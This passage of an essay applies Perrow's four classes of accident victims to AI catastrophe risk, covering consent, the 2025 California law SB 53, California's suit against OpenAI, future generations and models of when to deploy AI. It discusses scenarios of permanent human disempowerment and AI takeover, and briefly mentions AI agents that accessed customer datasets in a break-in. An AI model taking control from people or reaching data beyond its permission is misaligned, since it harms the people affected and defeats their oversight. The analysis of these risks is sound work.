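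The strength of this reply depends almost entirely on the size of the risk. Hubinger's estimate is at least ten thousand times the arsenic figure. Waisman also suggests that a vaccine maker might be justified in imposing a risk that kills one person on average if the vaccine saves 1,000 others. A 10 percent chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths. To match the vaccine's ratio, AI would have to save 800 billion lives, a hundred times the number of people alive. Waisman doesn't claim that 1,000 to 1 is the minimum, and a much lower ratio might be enough. But if the chance of extinction were only 1 in 100,000, AI would have to save 80 million lives to match the ratio, which powerful medical AI might well do. People often disagree about whether bystanders would rationally accept the deal because they disagree about the odds.

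Even if AI is a good bargain on average, people may differ on whether its risks are worth taking. Someone dying of an untreatable cancer might accept a 10 percent risk of extinction for a chance at a cure, while her healthy neighbor might not. Each of them can decide separately about drinking water, but an AI company decides for both.

Elected governments could answer this, since they already accept risks on behalf of citizens who would individually refuse. Douglas and colleagues allow for this because they hold that power over others stops being arbitrary when effective rules limit it, or when the people exposed have asked someone to decide for them and can hold that person to account. This is probably developers' best reply. If a legislature examined the danger and voted to permit it, that would be a kind of consent, and those who lost the vote would have had a say.

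A legislature that has merely failed to stop something is in a different position, which is why Russell directs his complaint at governments. American voters also cannot consent for Kenyans. Countries have always put foreigners at risk, for example by burning coal, as defenders can point out, but the foreigners have long objected to that too.

### When the operators die too

Perrow's scheme fits human extinction caused by AI worst, because all of this assumes that operators and bystanders have different things to fear, and in an extinction everyone would die. Even if 100,000 people worked on the most advanced models, they would be about one in 80,000 of the dead, so Perrow's decision to leave operators out of the count would make no practical difference.

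It also doesn't fit the analysis by Douglas and colleagues, who use five standard relationships between the people who decide, benefit and bear the risk. None of the five has a decision-maker who profits and also shares the danger with an outsider. In their analysis, moral hazard arises because the decision-maker is safe, but nobody would be safe in an extinction. So one might hope that executives who could die in the accident would be very careful.

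Perrow thought that commercial aviation, an industry with similar incentives, was "uniquely favored to support safety efforts," since its profits depend on safety and pilots die in the same crashes as their passengers. Yet he found that its safety record had stopped improving because competition pushed airlines to get more out of their planes and crews. He also found that new safety equipment on ships had mostly let them operate faster. Piccard describes how such pressure reaches workers, who may believe that they can't follow every safety rule and still produce enough to keep their jobs.

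Aviation is weaker evidence for Perrow's pessimism today than it was in 1984, because flying has become much safer since then. But airlines and regulators made it safer partly by studying a long series of crashes, and nobody would be left to learn from an AI accident that caused human extinction.

The race among AI companies looks a lot like production pressure. *AI arms race risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that Russell thinks the heads of the largest companies understand the danger but are still locked in an "arms race." Even sincere fear may do little to change this. Suppose one company could lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point by pausing for a year, which would prevent 80 million expected deaths. The chief executive would personally get one eight-billionth of this benefit, while the company would bear most of the cost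 and perhaps lose its lead. Executives share the danger, so they have a selfish reason to reduce it, but a purely selfish calculation leaves out the other eight billion people. This may help explain why Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for companies and countries to "pace" AI together, as Franzen reports.

Executives may also like the gamble more than other people do. Someone who expects to become immensely rich, or to see AI cure aging in time to benefit from it, could accept odds that would horrify most bystanders. Their willingness to take the risk doesn't justify imposing it on others, just as a mountaineer's courage doesn't justify forcing strangers to climb a dangerous face.

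### What the law offers each class

SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, defines catastrophic risk partly by whether a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Perrow's threshold for users was 100 deaths, and he didn't count the injured. The larger difference is that SB 53 has no classes of victim, so it counts the deaths of 51 engineers the same as those of 51 schoolchildren. Perrow would not have counted the engineers, and he set no minimum for bystanders. The law does give special protection to employees who work on safety when they report serious dangers, but this is because of what they know.

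Under SB 53's approach, nobody has to decide whether the maintenance crew are operators, but the definition also doesn't distinguish people who accepted a danger from people who never heard of it. The law mainly requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which gives bystanders information but no way to refuse the risk.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face break-in. He says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet ruled.

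Bonta's two main claims protect different people. The first, under the Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI misled the public about safety, which chiefly concerns its customers. Florida had already sued over harm to users in particular, and the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes that case as partly about children. California's other main claim is public nuisance, which Xinhua explains as interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. Bystanders have those rights without being customers, so this claim suits them much better.

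The monetary remedies suit them less well. California is seeking $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, though the court might count far more. Penalties would go to public funds, and restitution would presumably go to people who had paid OpenAI. The owners of the five customer datasets that the agents accessed at Hugging Face would probably have to bring their own claims.

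Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, is optimistic about such claims. She argues that because an AI agent has no money, the company that controls it should pay, much as an employer pays for an employee's mistakes. The company should be liable even if it could not predict exactly how its system would go wrong, provided the general danger was foreseeable. On this view, public warnings from a company's own staff could be used as evidence against it. She also expects insurers to push companies toward caution, and to price the risk accurately as they collect data.

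This could work for frozen bank accounts, and perhaps for an accident on the scale of Bhopal, but not for the largest accidents. According to Waisman, American regulators value preventing one death at around $10 million. That figure is based on what people will pay to avoid very small risks, so it doesn't measure damages, but at that rate a million deaths would come to $10 trillion. A company with far less money than that would go bankrupt, and its shareholders would lose only what they had invested. Insurers couldn't cover the rest, and they would have no earlier catastrophes to base premiums on. If humanity went extinct, no one would be left to sue or be paid.

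A company that can't pay for the worst accident has too little financial reason to prevent it, because other people bear any losses beyond the point of bankruptcy. So for bystanders, the most useful part of California's suit is probably the request for court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices while the damage is still small.

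## Future generations as victims of an AI catastrophe

Radiation and toxic chemicals create Perrow's fourth-party victims by injuring children in the womb or by staying dangerous long enough to injure people born later. Piccard finds this class "particularly troublesome" because its members get nothing from the risky activity and bear much of its burden. A failed AI system leaves no toxic residue of its own, so it would have to harm future people in some other way.

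### Injury, disempowerment and extinction

An AI catastrophe could harm future generations most simply through an ordinary toxin. If an AI system running a chemical plant caused a leak like the one at Bhopal in 1984, the gas would injure fetuses as it did then, and Perrow's class would apply unchanged. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, considers AI failures that shut down hospitals, and language models that help a group to build biological weapons. Either could also injure children before birth, and in all three cases AI would be a new cause of a known kind of injury.

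AI could also leave future generations a worse world. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent human disempowerment as people losing their influence over where civilization goes, with no realistic way to regain it. They note that people might survive this and even prosper. Bales adopts the philosopher Toby Ord's broader idea of existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A permanent dystopian dictatorship would count as one. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe another possibility, value lock-in, in which AI freezes today's moral and political views before anyone has had time to improve them.

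People born a century into such a world would bear the consequences of a decision made before their birth, which is what Perrow had in mind. But they might be perfectly healthy, and the harm would be to their power to make decisions. There might also be no accident. Sienicki and Sienicki describe institutions gradually handing over one decision after another until nobody can take them back. Every system could work as designed throughout, as with ordinary pollution, which Perrow excluded from his subject for that reason.

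Extinction is the AI catastrophe that fits Perrow's fourth class of victims, fetuses and future generations, worst. It would kill the fetuses alive at the time, but no later generation would exist for it to injure. As Perrow counts victims, an accident that killed everyone could have far fewer in the fourth class than one that left survivors in a poisoned world. He expected the number of people involved to rise steeply from operators to future generations, but in an extinction it would drop almost to nothing at the last class.

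### The non-identity problem

A philosophical puzzle threatens the claim that a disempowered future would have victims at all. Derek Parfit, who described it in 1976, later named it the non-identity problem. The law professor Gregory Crespi explains it with an example about nuclear waste. Crespi (2007), in *What's Wrong With Dumping Radioactive Wastes in the Ocean?*, imagines a government that seals its most radioactive waste in steel barrels, which should last about 200 years, and drops them into the Pacific. This frees billions of dollars a year for other uses. It also seems a clear wrong to whoever is alive when the barrels leak. The argument that it wrongs nobody goes like this:

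1. The policy slightly changes people's daily lives, so some couples conceive at a different moment. A different sperm meets the egg, and a different child is born.
2. Those children grow up and affect when other people conceive. Within a few decades, by Crespi's estimate, everyone being born is someone who would not have existed without the policy.
3. When the barrels leak, everyone they injure therefore owes their existence to the decision to dump the waste.
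4. Nearly all of these people have lives worth living, and would rather exist with the leak than not exist.
5. Harming people means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The dumping did not do that to anyone the leak injured, so it harmed none of them.

Crespi accepts the conclusion only if an act matters morally solely through its effects on particular people, and he argues that the living would then owe distant generations nothing. He still doesn't recommend the dumping, because he thinks governments should respect the wishes of living people who want to protect their descendants. He also counts anyone conceived before a policy begins as an existing person, which splits Perrow's fourth class in two, so the children in the womb at Bhopal have an ordinary complaint, but people conceived long after a decision may have none.

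Suppose a company releases an AI system in 2027, and by 2060 people have permanently lost control to it. A technology on that scale would change where people work and whom they meet, so it would affect who is born, and much faster than barrels on the seabed would. Everyone born in 2127 would not have existed without the release. If they were comfortable, the argument implies that the company had not harmed any of them.

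The puzzle is therefore most troublesome for the mildest kinds of disempowerment. It does not apply to a dictatorship so cruel that its subjects would rather not have been born, or to later decisions that affect people who already exist. A government that could restore human control in 2090 but refused would harm everyone alive at the time. If the loss of control is permanent, however, no one can restore it later, so the original release is the only decision to blame.

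### Two replies

Some philosophers reject the fifth step because a person can have a complaint without being worse off than if she had never existed. Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who agree, for money, to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child may be glad to be alive and would not exist without the deal, but the couple have surely wronged it. Similarly, people born in 2127 might have a right to some say in how their world is run, and the company would have created a world in which nobody could respect that right.

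A defender of the puzzle can answer that these particular people could never have had such a say, since their only alternative was not to exist. That doesn't seem to excuse the couple, who could have refused the money. But the appeal to rights works for slavery and perhaps for permanent political powerlessness, while it is much harder to name a right that a slightly higher cancer rate violates.

Parfit replied that an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for nobody. Crespi recounts Parfit's example of a woman with a temporary illness. If she conceives now, her child will have a handicap, but if she waits until she recovers, she will have a different child without one. Conceiving now harms no one, since the first child could not have been born any other way, yet most people think she has a good reason to wait. Parfit held that this reason is just as strong as it would be if conceiving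 now harmed a particular child, a position he called the No Difference View. It implies that a free population in 2127 would be better than a powerless one, even if the two had no members in common.

This works well when both futures contain the same number of people. When the numbers differ, comparing them requires a rule for trading the quality of lives against their quantity, and Parfit never found one he could accept. Simply adding up well-being leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a big enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. By that rule, a future in which an AI system kept 100 billion people in dull comfort might be better than one in which ten billion people governed themselves. This gap in the theory doesn't affect the equal-numbers case, in which it is better for the people of 2127 to be free.

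### The lives that extinction would prevent

Crespi calls people who will now never be born "nonexistent in any meaningful sense." If he is right, they cannot be victims, and the human toll of extinction is the roughly eight billion people alive at the time, which is still far beyond anything Perrow ranked.

Parfit thought this left out most of the loss. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. He supposed most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors could rebuild and human history might continue for an enormously long time. Ord makes a similar argument, pointing to the trillions of people who might live later. If one trillion people would otherwise live in the future, cutting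 the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves an expected eight million people alive today and one billion not yet born.

The obvious difficulty is that a couple who decide not to have children also prevent a life, and hardly anyone thinks they have done something terrible. The philosopher David Benatar goes further and argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm, so extinction would spare future people that harm. Crespi finds this far less plausible than Parfit's view, since most people seem glad to be alive.

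On Parfit's view, the end of human history could be the worst part of an extinction even though nobody would be left to suffer it, so his position doesn't require counting unborn people as victims. Perrow's method doesn't account for such a loss, so anyone using his four classes to judge AI would have to add it separately.

### Who gains from running the risk

Perrow's premise that the fourth class, future generations, gets no benefit is fairly convincing for nuclear waste, since people use the electricity now and their descendants must guard the waste. It is much less convincing for AI. If AI led to a cure for cancer, everyone born afterward would benefit. Future people might gain more than anyone from AI that turned out to be safe, while people alive today would face either the initial risk or the harms of delay.

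The economist Charles Jones built a simple model of this trade in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). For illustration, he assumes that AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction for each year of use. The valuations American regulators use imply that a year of life is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year. This multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying. In the model, society should keep using the AI until the multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is 10.

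How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money stops making life better. Under one standard assumption, called log utility, the multiple rises by one each time the natural logarithm of consumption does. To go from 6 to 10, people must become e⁴, or about 55, times richer. That takes 40 years at 10 percent growth, so society should accept 40 years of a 1 percent yearly risk, which add up to about a 33 percent chance of extinction. Another common assumption puts a ceiling on how good wealth can make a year of life. Society should then stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total risk has reached 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society should not start under either assumption.

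Counting future generations does not change these answers, because population size and the weight given to the future multiply the gains and losses equally and so cancel out. This follows from Jones's assumption that everyone who ever lives shares in the new wealth, which is the opposite of Perrow's premise.

In a second version of the model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI, and future people do affect the result. The table gives the highest risk worth taking when AI brings unlimited wealth but wealth can improve a life only up to a limit.

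| What AI brings | Ordinary weight on the future | More weight on the future |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited wealth | 7% | 3% |
| Unlimited wealth, and half the yearly death rate | 30% | 91% |

The top row is expected, since people who care more about the future should be more careful with it. The 91 percent is startling, and it arises because longer lives mean more people alive at any time, generation after generation. With little discounting, those additional years of life outweigh nearly everything else. But Jones compares AI now with no AI ever. If people could make AI safer first, future generations could have the long lives later without so much risk. He mentions that it may be best to delay until the risk is lower, but leaves this out of the calculation.

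### The cost of waiting

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers only people who already exist, which excludes nearly all of Perrow's fourth class. Bostrom likens humanity to a patient deciding on risky surgery for a fatal disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette that Russell and others have used. About 170,000 people die every day. He estimates that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Medicine developed with it might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give an expected 1,400 years. On these figures, the gamble increases life expectancy as long as the chance of dying from it is below about 97 percent.

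That figure compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom also works out when to launch if safety research keeps lowering the risk, and the results are much less extreme. An average living person has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying during each year of waiting. If research cuts the risk from AI by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch under his formula is when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, that takes about nine years. The old, the sick and the poor should generally want to launch sooner, because they have less to lose or less time to wait.

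By the same reasoning, the best time to launch is much later if the aim is to give future generations the best chance of existing. A few decades' delay hardly matters to a history that could last for millions of years. The main danger in waiting is then that something other than AI wipes out humanity first. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of this is 0.1 percent a year. It is then best to launch when the risk from AI has fallen to just under 1 percent. If that risk starts at 50 percent, the wait grows to about 38 years. At today's death rate, more than 1.7 billion people would die during the additional 28 years, and safe AI might have saved many of them.

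The 38-year figure assumes that safety research keeps up its pace. Bostrom expects it to slow once researchers have solved the easier problems, in which case a long wait would achieve less. Still, the direction of the change is clear. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, while selfish actors should be willing to take bigger ones.

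In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treats Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom favors developing the capability quickly but suggests a short pause before full deployment. He leaves the interests of possible future people for later work and says his models do not by themselves support any policy.

The interests of living people and future generations differ much less over paying for safety than over delay. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, gives future generations no weight and assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years, with spending able to eliminate half of it. Under these assumptions, the best level of safety spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. That figure depends on how effective the spending is, which nobody knows. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring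 about future people*, however, argues that making AI safety a strong priority probably takes some concern for people not yet born, not just self-interest.

### Who could speak for them

Unlike living bystanders, the unborn cannot vote or protest, so they depend on others to act for them. On Crespi's approach, only the sympathy of living people protects them, and he admits that this sympathy could weaken if more people accepted his argument.

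Courts offer future people limited help. A guardian could in principle sue for them, as one can for a child, but would have to show that the defendant had injured them. Crespi thinks courts should turn away people who sue over the events that led to their birth, since those events left them no worse off. A guardian for the people of 2127 would meet the same objection.

A legal duty to look after the future avoids this problem because nobody has to identify a victim. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 imposes such a duty on public bodies, which must meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. It also created a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review a public body's actions and recommend changes. The body must publish a response, but it can decline the recommendations if it has a good reason. The duty doesn't bind private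 companies, so even in Wales it would not stop an AI developer from releasing a dangerous model.

A commissioner with real power over AI would still have to decide what to ask for. People born in 2127 would presumably want both the medicine AI could help produce and protection from catastrophe, and the right length of delay depends on risks that nobody can measure well. It is easier to justify opposing any transfer of control to AI that later people could not reverse. Trustees who manage a child's property normally try not to give away what the child could never recover. A trustee for future generations could likewise oppose such a transfer without guessing whether later people would want to reverse it.
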